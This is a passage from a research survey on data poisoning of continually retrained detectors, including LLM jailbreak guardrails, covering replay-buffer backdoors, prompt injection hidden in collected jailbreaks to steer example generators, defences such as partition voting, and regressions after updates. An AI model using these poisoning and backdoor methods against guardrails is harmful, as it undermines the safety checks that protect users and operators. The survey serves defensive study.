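On average, the removed point lies at the centre. An accepted point can lie at most r away, so it moves the centre by at most r/n on average. If every accepted point comes from the attacker, the number needed is about

n × d/r

A detector that always drops its oldest point is easier to move. The points it drops lie behind the moving centre, so an attacker needs only about half as many poisoned points to move the centre a long way.

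Things change if the detector never discards anything. The first poisoned point moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the next by r/(n + 2), and so on. After m points, the total is about r × ln(1 + m/n). To move the centre by d, the attacker therefore needs about

n × (exp(d/r) − 1)

points. The difference is small over short distances and enormous over long ones. These are the numbers for a detector that starts with 1,000 points:

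| Distance to move the centre | Fixed window of 1,000 points | All points kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × r | 1,000 | about 1,700 |
| 2 × r | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| 5 × r | 5,000 | about 147,000 |
| 10 × r | 10,000 | about 22 million |

Keeping all past data also makes the detector slow to follow legitimate changes. If normal activity suddenly moved by r, a detector with a window of 1,000 points would need about 700 new points to move halfway there, but one that had kept a million points would need another million. A detector that can follow slow drift can also follow slow drift created by an attacker, and Kumar and colleagues' result on self-training involves the same trade-off.

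### When the attacker supplies only part of the data

An attacker rarely supplies all of the accepted data. Let v be the attacker's share, and suppose that the other points keep their original average. If the centre has moved by c, an attacker's point can pull it forward by at most r/n, while an ordinary point pulls it back by c/n on average. The expected movement per accepted point is

[v × r − (1 − v) × c] / n

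This reaches zero when c = r × v / (1 − v), and the centre stops there however long the attacker continues. An attacker who supplies 5% of the accepted data can move the centre by only 0.05r. The limit is 0.25r at 20%, r at 50%, and 4r at 80%.

The cap depends on the attacker's share of the data that reaches a particular detector. Someone who produces 1% of a company's network traffic may produce half of the traffic to one rarely used server at night. If the company keeps a separate definition of normal for that server, v is 50%. The attacker's share can also rise during the attack. Once the centre has moved, the detector may reject some ordinary points on the far side, so the attacker supplies a larger share of the accepted data. But those rejections are false alarms, which may alert the operator.

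### How a small share can ruin a narrow slice

Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a more general limit in work published in 1993. If an attacker controls a share b of the training data, including its labels, no learning method can guarantee an error rate below

b / (1 − b)

That is about 1.01% when b is 1%, 5.3% when b is 5% and 11.1% when b is 10%.

Suppose an attacker supplied 100 of the 10,000 items in a training set. Among the other 9,900, 100 belong to a narrow category, such as questions about a particular medicine, and all of those are correctly labelled benign. The attacker's 100 items look just like them but are labelled harmful. The training set now has 100 examples of each label for the same kind of item, and the learning method has no way to determine which labels are correct. If it learns the wrong ones, the detector will misclassify the whole category. Collecting more data won't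 help if the attacker's share stays the same.

The detector fails on every item in the category, but its overall error is only 1.01% because the category makes up 1.01% of honest traffic. A narrower category needs fewer poisoned samples: about 0.1% of the training data is enough for one that makes up 0.1% of honest traffic. If the detector then blocks every question in that category, its overall false positive rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. A release test with 1,000 randomly chosen benign items would contain one such question on average.

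No detector can guarantee a worst-case error below the limit, and a particular detector can do much worse, as SpamBayes did. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that poisoning about 1% of a rapid-response classifier's training data could cause errors on nearly all targeted inputs.

### Corrupted replay buffers

Many retraining loops mix stored old samples into each round of training, a method called replay. Replay reduces forgetting, but an error in the stored data can affect every later version.

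Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, tested what happens when someone tampers with the training records a detector stores for later replay. They used 1.14 million records of network connections from 2017, about 77% of them harmless. The detector trained in four stages, each introducing two new classes of traffic. After each stage, it stored 1%, 5% or 10% of the training records from every class.

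With an intact 1% store, the final version classified more than 99% of the test records correctly. When Ariffin and colleagues gave every stored record a wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.53%, almost the same as the 0.52% they measured with no stored records. The two classes introduced in the last stage make up 0.52% of the test data, so the detector probably classified few records from other classes correctly.

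The 1% is the size of the store, not the share of training data that was wrong. In the last stage, the new attacks supplied 3,545 training records, while a 1% store held about 6,800, so roughly two thirds of the training data had wrong labels. The detector also received fresh examples of harmless traffic only in the first stage. After that, everything it learned about harmless traffic came from the corrupted store. A real network produces harmless traffic every day, which might limit the damage. Ariffin and colleagues tested replay in that setting but didn't repeat the attacks on the store there.

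An operator would notice such a collapse at once. Ariffin and colleagues also planted a backdoor, which was much less visible. They altered the timing values of some stored records and labelled them benign, aiming to make later versions let through attacks with the same timing pattern.

| Size of the store | Accuracy with an intact store | Accuracy with the backdoor | Average F1 across classes, intact store | Average F1 across classes, backdoor |
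|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5–99.7% | 99.9% | 0.935–0.947 | 0.968 |
| 10% | 99.9% | 97.8% | 0.995 | 0.893 |

The average F1 score was a clearer warning sign than accuracy when the store was larger. With the smaller store, the poisoned detector scored higher than the intact ones on both measures, so neither measure would have revealed the backdoor.

Ariffin and colleagues estimated how often attacks with the timing pattern passed as benign. Six of their nine estimates are between 95% and 100%. The other three are 150%, 199% and 220%, which are impossible for a success rate. The calculation produced these values because it divided extra errors by the number of test records altered in the latest stage. In some cases, records altered in earlier stages added errors but weren't counted in that total, and in one case the total was so small that ordinary variation between versions distorted the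 result. The experiment is good evidence that a backdoor can survive in a replay store, but the exact rates are uncertain. The experiment also used one dataset and one random seed, and assumed that the attacker could change stored records directly.

### When more poison weakened the attack

Drift detectors such as CADE and Transcendent add an obstacle for attackers, because analysts inspect the files that look most unusual. In a 2026 study of these two systems, Yang and colleagues assumed that analysts examine the 500 most unusual files in a month. To succeed, a malicious file has to fool the malware classifier into labelling it benign and stay out of those 500.

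Yang and colleagues assumed a weaker attacker than Ariffin and colleagues did, one who knew only 10% of the original training data and couldn't change any label. The poisoned samples were all harmless programs, correctly labelled as benign, that carried a chosen set of features. The attacker later added the same features to malware.

Poisoning made one Android malware classifier easier to evade. When the attacker could change 50 features of an app, 71 to 72% of malicious apps got past the original classifier, and 87 to 88% got past it after it had trained on 4,000 poisoned apps.

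Poisoning added nothing for Windows files with the largest changes allowed. The changes alone got 96 to 100% of the malware past the original classifier, compared with 87 to 100% when the training set included 100 poisoned files. A high success rate after poisoning therefore doesn't prove that the poison caused it.

When Yang and colleagues counted only the malware that fooled both the classifier and the drift detector, adding more poisoned samples sometimes lowered the attack's success rate. They attribute this to CADE's neural network, which must be able to rebuild each file and so must keep the poisoned samples distinguishable from one another. There is little room for them near the centre of the benign class, so as their number grows, the network places files with the chosen features further out, where they look more unusual.

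In one of the Windows tests, increasing the number of poisoned files from 100 to 1,000 raised their average distance from the benign centre from 1.15 to 2.33. With a larger network, the distance fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. The effect therefore depends on the drift detector's design and was strongest where the network had little capacity.

This is an unreliable defence because an attacker can use fewer samples, which are also harder to find. However, the study assumed that every file added during retraining came from the attacker. In a real loop, files from other sources would take some of those places.

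Even without poisoning, some drift detectors are easier to fool than others. In tests of altered Windows malware, Transcendent was much easier to fool when it used the malware classifier's own internal representation of each file than when it used a separately trained network.

### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-known case of deliberate poisoning in a working detector involves Gmail's spam filter. In a 2018 overview of attacks on machine learning, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that advanced spammers regularly tried to mislead the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

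Bursztein's account is first-hand evidence from someone with access to the data, and it is strong evidence that such attempts happen. It is much weaker evidence about any damage they caused, because it doesn't give the filter's error rates before and after the attempts, and outsiders can't check the reports. Google also had an obvious reason not to publish details that would help spammers.

When antivirus companies share verdicts, one company's false label can spread to others. Joseph Menn of Reuters reported in 2015 that Kaspersky had, five years earlier, described an experiment that showed this. The company created ten harmless files and marked them as malicious on VirusTotal. Within a week and a half, up to 14 other companies had also declared the files dangerous. Kaspersky ran the experiment to expose copying, not as a hostile attack.

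Menn also reported a more serious allegation by two former Kaspersky employees. They said the company had secretly altered harmless files to make them look malicious, so that competitors' products would flag the originals. Kaspersky denied it. Microsoft, AVG and Avast had told Reuters that someone had tried to trigger false alarms in their products this way, but they didn't name a culprit. The evidence that these attempts happened is therefore stronger than the evidence that Kaspersky was behind them.

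## Which safeguards keep bad samples out or limit the harm they do?

An operator can act against bad samples when they arrive, during data preparation, during training, or after a new version is built. Acting early usually takes less work, because a sample that never enters the training data can't affect later versions. But some bad samples look ordinary on arrival, so the operator also needs ways to limit the harm they do later.

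### Records, caps and delays

The most basic safeguard is a record of each sample's provenance: where it came from, when it arrived and who or what labelled it. For a machine-written example, the record also identifies the observed attack that the example imitates. Caps, delays and later removal all depend on this record, although it doesn't keep bad samples out by itself. In CAITLYN, Liang and colleagues' loop for writing rules against prompt injection, each new rule lists the earlier rules it was derived from.

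Once the operator has recorded the sources, it can cap each one's share of the training data, which limits how far a single attacker can shift the detector. The cap has to apply to observed attacks, before a language model generates more examples from them, because the finished examples would all appear to come from the operator's own software. For a new subject, Sangfor's loop turns about 30 collected examples into 4,000 training examples, so each collected example shapes about 130 of them. In a test by Huang and colleagues, 18 poisoned jailbreaks were enough to supply about 1% of a training set of 6,000.

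A strict cap can also block good evidence, because a new attack may hit only one customer at first. Caps are weak where accounts are free, because an attacker can open many of them. If each account can supply 1% of the data, an attacker with 20 accounts can supply 20%.

CAITLYN also waits 60 minutes between runs of its loop and allows at most ten runs a day. Liang and colleagues chose these limits to keep a flood of attacks from running up the computing bill. The limits would also slow an attacker who needs many updates, but not one who needs only a single bad rule.

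Waiting before using a new sample gives people and other systems time to correct its label. CAITLYN similarly delays new rules, which go live only after a trouble-free observation period or an operator's explicit approval. A delay helps only if new information arrives in the meantime. It also leaves users exposed to the new threat, which matters most for a jailbreak that people can share within hours.

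### Agreement between labellers

Requiring several labellers to agree, in case one is fooled, gave little extra protection in a test by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026). In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, they studied malware detectors that train on the verdicts of antivirus engines. When a single engine supplied the labels, poisoning made eight detectors misjudge 98% of the targeted files on average. With 13 engines, the average was 92%.

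Their rule labelled a file benign only if none of the 13 engines flagged it. This makes it harder to get malware labelled benign but easier to get a harmless file labelled malicious, since one false alarm is enough. In a smaller test on VirusTotal, which uses about 70 engines, altering malware reduced the average number of engines that flagged it from 52 to 29, so most of it would probably have kept its malicious label. Altering harmless files raised the average from zero to 26, which is enough for a malicious label under most voting rules.

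A fourteenth antivirus engine would probably add less than a labeller that runs the file and monitors what it does, because antivirus engines still depend heavily on known patterns in a file's bytes. Running every file takes much more computing time than scanning it, so an operator might reserve this check for the files that would change the detector most.

### Human confirmation

Ming and colleagues write that human confirmation makes Sangfor's loop "hard to poison". This is plausible, but they ran no poisoning test, so the size of the effect is unknown.

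Sangfor's staff confirm and describe each threat, but they don't read the 4,000 examples that models then write from the description. A language model checks those examples, using instructions drawn from the same description. If the description misplaces the line between harmful and benign, the examples and the check will both repeat the mistake. The software also keeps each set of checking instructions and reuses it if the threat returns.

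Reviewers can miss poisoned samples if they check only whether each one is a real attack. In Huang and colleagues' tests, every poisoned jailbreak was also a working jailbreak, so it would have passed that check. Reviewers would also have to notice text that the attack didn't need, which is hard when the attack is long or written in code.

CAITLYN users can choose to share attacks and rules with other installations, but sharing is off by default. A shared rule must pass automatic tests, a separate automated review and an audit by human experts before other installations receive it. Liang and colleagues did not test whether a poisoned contribution could pass all three checks.

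### Treating collected attacks as untrusted text

A collected attack may contain instructions meant for the language model that generates variants of it, a form of prompt injection. If the model follows them, it can write training examples the attacker chose, and the loop will label them harmful.

One defence is to screen each collected attack before generation. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to look for embedded instructions in 300 clean jailbreaks and in seven kinds of poisoned ones. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned jailbreaks overall and 24.1% of the hardest kind, and it wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. If an attacker needs 18 poisoned jailbreaks to reach 1% of the training data, screening at the average rate would let through about two, or about 0.1% of the data. The attacker could offset this by submitting ten times as many, unless a cap blocked the increase or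 a reviewer noticed it.

Removing the embedded instructions and keeping the rest of the text worked badly. In 35% of the correctly flagged cases, the cleaning step deleted the whole text, and in 56% it left traces of the embedded instructions. Discarding a flagged example is therefore safer, although this is a serious loss when the operator has only one example of a new attack.

Another defence is to use a generator that ignores embedded instructions. Huang and colleagues replaced their usual generator with Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection. They tested it against poisoning meant to make the detector block questions about professional law. The false positive rate on those questions fell from 98% to 0%.

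The result is strong, but the test covered only one subject and one kind of damage, false alarms, and did not include backdoors. The embedded instructions were fixed and handwritten. Huang and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to the defence could do much better, and they cite successful attacks on SecAlign. They also expect a specialised rewriting model to resist injection better than a leading general model but write worse variants.

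Neither defence helps if the poison contains no instructions. When Huang and colleagues put poisoned examples straight into the training data, bypassing the generator, the backdoor still worked.

CAITLYN also limits the risk by keeping the raw text of the triggering attack from the model that writes the rules. The model instead receives a summary with features such as keywords and length, along with similar attacks from an existing collection. This may be one reason the surviving rules were so narrow, since they rely on surface features of the text.

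### Protecting samples that are already in the store

Checking samples on arrival can't stop someone from changing them later. After their experiments with tampered replay stores, Ariffin and colleagues recommended protecting the store against changes, auditing it for unusual records and periodically rechecking old labels and features.

Software can protect the store by computing a short fingerprint of each record when the loop accepts it and again before every retraining. Any change to the record or its label will change the fingerprint. The operator has to keep the fingerprints where people with access to the store can't alter them. This takes few resources, but it does nothing about samples that were bad when they arrived. Ariffin and colleagues call these measures cheap compared with the damage from a backdoor, but didn't test them.

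### Training with and without a sample

Reject-on-negative-impact measures the harm a sample does. The operator trains a detector on trusted data, trains it again with the new sample added, and compares the two versions on a labelled test set. If the second makes noticeably more mistakes, the operator rejects the sample.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed this method for spam filters. It works well against their dictionary attack, because a single attack message can change how the filter scores most legitimate mail. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), the method blocked all the dictionary attack messages. The focused attack, which targets particular emails, remained hard to stop.

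The method fails when one sample does little measurable harm. If it takes 100 poisoned samples to make a detector block all questions about one medicine, adding any one of them may have no effect. Even all 100 would barely change the score on a random test set, and a backdoor might not change it at all.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) found this weakness in tests on the Android malware detector DREBIN. The method missed most poisoned samples whose negative impact was small, and the right threshold was hard to set by hand. The method worked best when the operator first removed only the most harmful samples, then lowered the threshold as the data became cleaner. A version that checks the attacker's intended targets caught more poisoned samples, but *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender must know those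 targets.

The method also requires a lot of computation, according to *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks* (2021), which warns that it can overfit when the dataset is small compared with the number of features. A simple spam filter retrains quickly, but Sangfor's guardrail takes about six hours, so testing 4,000 examples one at a time on the same hardware would take 24,000 hours, or nearly three years.

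An operator can test whole batches or sources instead, which takes one extra training run for each. This also reveals samples that do harm only in combination, if the test set covers the affected items. The test set must also reflect current policy. If a bank has just banned a subject, correct new examples will look harmful if the test set still has the old labels.

### Limiting the pull of unusual samples

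Training adjusts a detector to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it fits each example. A robust loss limits the influence of examples that the detector fits very badly. In one version, an example whose loss exceeds a set limit stops affecting the detector's parameters. Loss-based filtering removes the worst-fitting examples before a final round of training.

These methods work well against scattered honest mistakes, such as a newsletter that someone carelessly reported as spam. They are less suited to update loops. A new attack that the detector misses also fits badly at first, so the filter may discard the examples that the update is meant to teach. Deliberate poison, however, may fit well. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* notes that removing unusual samples misses inconspicuous poison, and cites a finding by Jagielski and colleagues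 that robust training methods did poorly against deliberate poisoning.

Yang and colleagues tested six defences on the poisoned malware detectors in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*. Five ranked the training files by how suspicious they looked and removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training data, so a good ranking could have removed most of them. When the labels came from 13 engines, the defences lowered the attack's success rate only from 92% to between 82% and 87% on average. When the labels came from one engine, they lowered it from 98% to around 90%.

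Loss-based filtering had the best average with 13 engines, but its effect varied between detectors. It cut the success rate from 100% to 55% on one detector that treats files as images, but the rate rose from 88% to 92% on another of the same kind, so an operator would have to test the filter on the detector in use.

### Partition voting

Partition voting can guarantee that a limited number of bad samples won't change a verdict. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a version in which a fixed formula assigns each training sample to one of k groups, based only on the sample itself. The operator trains a separate model on each group, and the models vote on every new item. Since each sample belongs to only one group, adding or removing it can change at most one vote.

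If the winning label has a votes and the runner-up has b, the verdict can't change as long as the number of samples added or removed is at most

(a − b) / 2, rounded down

Suppose 100 models vote 80 to 20 that a file is malware. Each added poisoned sample can switch at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two. The verdict therefore holds against 30 added samples, or 29 if ties go to the other label. An altered or relabeled sample counts twice, because the change removes one sample and adds another that may fall in a different group, so the verdict holds against only about 15 of those.

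The guarantee applies to each verdict separately. A 52-to-48 vote is guaranteed to hold against at most two added samples. The guarantee means that poisoning hasn't changed the verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the protection extends to backdoors, as long as the attacker's chosen feature wouldn't fool the models without poisoned training data.

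Each model sees only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy on difficult tasks. Levine and Feizi measured this on two standard image collections:

| Task | Models | Accuracy without poisoning | Added or removed images that half of the test images can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Colour photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
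| Colour photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Colour photographs | 1,000 | 44.5% | none, as fewer than half are classified correctly |

With 1,000 models, each was trained to classify photographs from only about 50 examples. More models allow stronger guarantees in principle, but only if they remain accurate enough for their predictions to match. All the models also have to process every new item, which would take a lot of computation for a guardrail that checks each message to a chatbot.

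The defence loses much less accuracy if the operator trusts the items and doubts only the labels. Each model can then learn general features from all the unlabelled data and use only its own group's labels. With this approach, 1,000 models reached 89.0% accuracy on the photographs, and half of the verdicts could withstand 392 changed labels. This could help when users report spam carelessly, but not when an attacker also supplies the messages.

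*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by letting the groups overlap. With k = 50, for example, the operator might split the data into 200 parts and give each part to four of 200 models. Each model still trains on about a fiftieth of the data, but the operator must run 200 models instead of 50.

Partition voting was also the sixth defence in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, where the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. Yang and colleagues used only five models and added 100 samples for each target, but even a unanimous vote of five can withstand only two added samples. Five models were therefore too few, but the result doesn't show how well a larger vote would work.

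Update loops create two further problems for the guarantee. If a generator turns one poisoned attack into 130 training examples, those examples can reach far more than 30 groups. An operator could put all variants of one attack in the same group, so that the guarantee applies to the number of observed attacks. That works only if the generator handles each attack separately, but Sangfor's generator uses about 30 examples at once. Self-training causes a similar problem over time, because the guarantee covers only one round of training on a given dataset. If poisoning changes some verdicts and those verdicts become labels in the next round, its effects can spread to many groups.

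### Using the age of data

Retraining loops usually record when each sample arrived. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) uses these dates to guarantee robustness even when the number of poisoned samples is unlimited, though the guarantee depends on when the poisoning happened and how long it lasted.

In a simple version, an operator trains one model on each week's data and takes a majority vote of the latest 13 models. An attacker who sends a million bad samples in one week can corrupt only that week's model. If the vote is 11 to 2, poisoning four of the weeks can't change the verdict, however many bad samples the attacker sends.

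The operator has to use the date of receipt, because an attacker can often choose the date written in a file. The method is also weak against slow poisoning that continues for months. A bigger problem for an update loop is that the method limits the influence of all recent samples, including real threats. If a jailbreak first appeared three weeks ago, only three of the 13 models have trained on it, and the other ten can outvote them. A stopgap rule could cover the jailbreak until enough of the models have trained on it.

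### Checking the new version for hidden damage

An operator can test a new version for a backdoor by adding a harmless-looking feature, such as a phrase or a timing pattern, to attacks that the detector already catches. If most of the attacks then get through, the feature may be a trigger. Extra text can also make a clean detector miss attacks, so the operator should run the same test on an older version for comparison.

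A probe can test only some of the enormous number of possible features. However, the backdoors in Huang and colleagues' experiments also responded to related phrases absent from the poisoned data, so a probe may not have to match the trigger exactly. There is no trigger to find if the attacker wants the detector to misjudge particular files without modifying them, as in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*.

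Operators can also train a second model without the most recent data and run it alongside the new version on the same live traffic, which requires no labels. The two models should disagree about the new threat, but unexpected disagreements elsewhere are worth investigating. For example, if the new version wrongly blocks every question about one medicine, and those questions make up 0.1% of a million benign items a day, the operator sees about 1,000 new disagreements a day, all on one subject.

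For Sangfor's guardrail, training the second model would take about six more hours. Comparing the two models misses poison old enough to be in both models' training data, and it can't reveal a backdoor until an item with the trigger appears in the traffic.

When someone reports a wrong verdict, the operator can also work backwards to the samples that caused it. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) does this by training models on different random subsets of the data and comparing their predictions. If a harmless message is blocked mainly by models that trained on a certain batch, that batch is a likely cause. Methods that only look for unusual samples don't start from the wrong verdict, so they can flag samples that are odd but harmless. Tracing needs many training runs, though, and someone has to notice the mistake first.

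### Removing a bad batch

Retraining from a clean base model, as Sangfor does, helps only if the operator also removes the bad data. If that data stays in the store, the next version will learn from it again.

The operator has to remove the bad samples and everything derived from them, including any variants written from a collected jailbreak. In a self-training loop, that also includes the labels that poisoned versions of the detector assigned. Without records of where each sample came from, the operator may have to discard weeks of data to be sure of removing everything affected.

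Reverting a bad round is simple if staff find the problem before the next round, but takes more work if they find it later. Each version of Sangfor's guardrail helps choose the examples for the next one, though it doesn't write the labels. If a poisoned version influenced that choice for three rounds, the operator would have to repeat the selection for all three with a clean version.

The novelty score also needs recalculating after the bad examples are removed, because those examples can make similar traffic look familiar and keep it from reaching reviewers.

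### When researchers assume the data is safe

Some studies of adaptive detectors do not consider poisoned training data. *GRAD* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attacks that spread over several actions by an AI agent, including attacks that poison the agent's memory. The detector gains a small specialist model for each new task, and Song and colleagues state that they trust the labelled data used for these updates.

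The assumption lets them study forgetting separately. Over a series of three tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points with their method, compared with 6.3 with ordinary replay. But the result applies to an operator who controls the labels. GRAD also reuses stored examples from earlier tasks, and Ariffin and colleagues' experiments are a good reason to test what happens when someone tampers with those examples.

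Liang and colleagues built several defences against poisoning of CAITLYN's rules, but they assume that no attacker steals the operator's login or gets a plausible bad contribution past the expert reviewers. They leave a full poisoning campaign against the review process as an open problem. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers won't adapt to their self-trained jailbreak detector. None of these studies shows that its loop would stay safe if attackers could influence what it learns.

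### Is there an unavoidable trade-off?

Huang and colleagues argue that a rapid-response system can't adapt quickly, generalise well and resist poisoning all at once. This is a conjecture, which they state in a closing discussion without a proof or definitions precise enough to support one. Their experiments show that certain detectors and generators were vulnerable, but don't rule out a better design.

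The argument is somewhat persuasive, because a loop that adapts to a new attack from a few examples gives each example a lot of influence and leaves people little time to check them. A detector that generalises well from real attack samples may also generalise from poisoned ones.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures a limit on how many poisoned samples any learning method can withstand. If the most efficient method needs n clean training samples to classify an item correctly, and the training set has N samples, the limit is N / n, up to a constant factor. If this is right, partition voting is close to the best possible defence when its models learn as efficiently as possible.

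The formula suggests that a detector retrained sooner can withstand fewer bad examples. Suppose a detector needs 10 examples to learn a new threat. Ignoring the constant factor, it can withstand about three bad examples if the operator retrains it on 30, and about 30 if the operator waits for 300.

It gives less support to the idea that generalisation and resistance must conflict. A detector that generalises better needs fewer examples, so it can withstand more bad ones. If it needed five examples of the new threat instead of 10, the operator with 30 could withstand about six bad ones without waiting longer.

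## How can an update improve the average and still lose old detections?

Even with clean training data, an update can raise the average score and still cause negative flips, which are items the old version got right and the new version gets wrong.

### Counting gains and losses

An update also causes positive flips, which are old mistakes that the new version corrects. The negative flip rate (NFR) is the number of negative flips divided by the number of test items, and the positive flip rate (PFR) is the same fraction for positive flips.

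Let s be the share of items that both versions get right. The old version's accuracy is s + NFR, because it was also right on the items that later flipped. The new version's accuracy is s + PFR. Forgetting, the fall in accuracy on older data, is therefore

forgetting = (s + NFR) − (s + PFR) = NFR − PFR

Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, use this identity to separate forgetting from the loss of individual detections. Suppose that a detector is right on 7 of 10 items and the operator can choose between two updates:

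| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions kept | 6 | 4 |
| Negative flips | 1 | 3 |
| Positive flips | 1 | 3 |
| Correct after the update | 7 | 7 |
| Forgetting | 0 | 0 |

Both updates leave accuracy unchanged, but B loses three times as many correct decisions.

The identity compares a version with the one just before it. Researchers usually measure forgetting against the best earlier version, so losses from several updates can add up to far more than one update's NFR.

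In 2016, Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues at Google studied the same problem in *Launch and Iterate*. They used the term prediction churn for the share of items on which two versions disagree. If accuracy rises from 90% to 91%, churn can range from 1%, where every change is an improvement, to 19%, where the new version fixes 10% of the items and breaks 9%.

With only two labels, every disagreement is either a positive or a negative flip, so

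NFR = (churn − gain in accuracy) / 2

An operator can measure churn without labels by running both versions on the same traffic, but needs some labels to estimate the gain.

Krisiloff (2019), in *Churning Out Machine Learning Models*, measured these losses at the security company FireEye. A malware detector trained on Windows files from January to August 2017 was 99.10% accurate on files from November and December. Adding its mistakes from September and October to the training data and retraining it raised the accuracy to 99.33%. The new version still misclassified 246 files that the old one had classified correctly, or 0.12% of the test files. By these figures, it fixed about three errors for each one it introduced.

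### Why flips happen

Training usually minimises the average loss over all examples. A change that fixes four items and breaks three others can therefore improve the average, and the calculation doesn't include whether the previous version got those three right.

Chance alone causes many flips. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) trained the same image classifier twice on the same data, starting from different random parameters. The error rates were almost identical, 30.24% and 30.29%, but 6.44% of the test images went from right to wrong.

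A detector can also lose old detections because its latest training included little old data. Ghiani and colleagues cite a testing institute that records about 450,000 new malware samples a day, and that volume makes it hard to retrain on everything.

A detector can start to make new errors even if nobody has changed it. Some guardrails read the internal activations of the chatbot they protect, so replacing the chatbot's model changes their scores. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a cut-off to flag 1% of benign prompts and kept it fixed while they replaced the underlying model. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In another comparison it fell by at least half, which left the guardrail more permissive than its operator intended.

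The chance that the guardrail ranked a random harmful prompt above a random benign one changed by less than 0.6 percentage points in every comparison, so a test of ranking alone would have missed the problem. Rescoring stored benign prompts and choosing a new cut-off restored the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons of the study's first phase, without any new labels.

The stored prompts need protection too. With a 1% target, about 10 of 1,000 stored prompts should score above the cut-off. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 stored prompts with harmful ones that scored very high, the planted prompts accounted for those 10, and the cut-off rose. The guardrail then caught only 0.6 to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

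A change in scores can also break other software that uses them. Krisiloff gives the example of an alert rule that fires when a web address scores above 0.9, or above 0.5 if it's also on a blocklist. If retraining raises the scores of all .com addresses, the rule will produce more alerts even if the detector still ranks addresses well.

### Old malware can return

A lost detection matters less if the threat has disappeared, but attackers often reuse malware. Ghiani and colleagues note that a fairly small number of Android malware families dominate for several years, with new variants continuing to appear. A signature, which matches a known pattern in a file, can still catch an exact copy after the model stops detecting it. Small changes to the file can evade the signature, so the operator needs the model to recognise variants.

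Keeping every signature also costs money. In November 2025, ClamAV (2025), an open-source antivirus project, announced that it would retire signatures that no longer matched files in its data feeds. Its collection had grown without limit since 2002, which raised distribution costs and made it too large for some servers' memory. The following month, ClamAV reported that its main signature file had shrunk from about 163 MiB to 85 MiB and its daily file from about 62 MiB to 22 MiB.

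ClamAV's staff promise to restore signatures they have removed if attackers bring back the old malware. That would not help anyone infected before then, but the staff at least know which detections they have given up. An operator who retrains a model has to compare the old and new versions to find out which detections the new one has lost.

### How much malware Android detectors lost

Ghiani and colleagues tested detectors on two collections of Android apps. The first, ELSA, has 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware. The second, named after *TESSERACT*, has 237,042 apps from 2014 to 2018. The researchers updated the detectors with three months of apps at a time and tested each new version on held-out apps from every period so far.

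They compared five methods meant to reduce forgetting. Replay adds stored old apps to the training data, while A-GEM uses them only to adjust training steps that would interfere with earlier learning. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI) penalise changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier data. Learning without forgetting (LwF) trains the new version to give outputs similar to the old one's.

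These are the shares of malware that went from caught to missed in an average update of a small neural network:

| Training method | ELSA | TESSERACT |
|---|---|---|
| New apps only | 3.17% | 2.92% |
| Replay, with 200 stored apps | 2.76% | 2.28% |
| A-GEM | 3.46% | 2.83% |
| EWC | 3.38% | 2.93% |
| SI | 3.40% | 2.92% |
| LwF | 1.48% | 1.87% |
| All apps so far | 1.16% | 0.54% |

A-GEM, EWC and SI lost slightly more malware detections on ELSA than training on new apps alone, though the differences are well within the variation in the results. Ghiani and colleagues gave the EWC and SI penalties a weight of only 0.001, which may have been too low to have much effect, so the table is weak evidence against those two methods in general.

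The percentages are shares of all malware. The detector trained only on new ELSA apps caught about 84% of malware, so it lost about 3.8% of its detections with each update.

Its benign flip rate is much lower, at 0.48%, but it applies to many more apps because most apps are benign. Among 10,000 apps with ELSA's mix of malware and benign apps, an average update would lose about 32 malware detections and wrongly flag about 43 benign apps that the old version had passed.

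Other detectors lost more. A linear model updated with SI lost 6.44% of malware per update. A deeper neural network that read the apps' low-level instructions lost 7.08% when trained only on new apps and 2.91% when trained on all apps so far.

### Penalising departures from the old version

Positive-congruent training, which Yan and colleagues introduced, adds a penalty when the new version's outputs differ from the old one's. The penalty is larger for items that the old version got right. Its loss is

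total loss = classification loss + λ × sum over items of [α + β × r] × ½‖new output − old output‖²

Here, r is 1 if the old version classified the item correctly and 0 if it didn't. The setting α controls the penalty on every item, β adds to the penalty on items the old version got right, and λ scales the whole penalty.

Suppose λ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the new output differs from the old one by 3. Half the squared distance is 4.5. The penalty is 6.75 if the old version was right and 4.5 if it was wrong.

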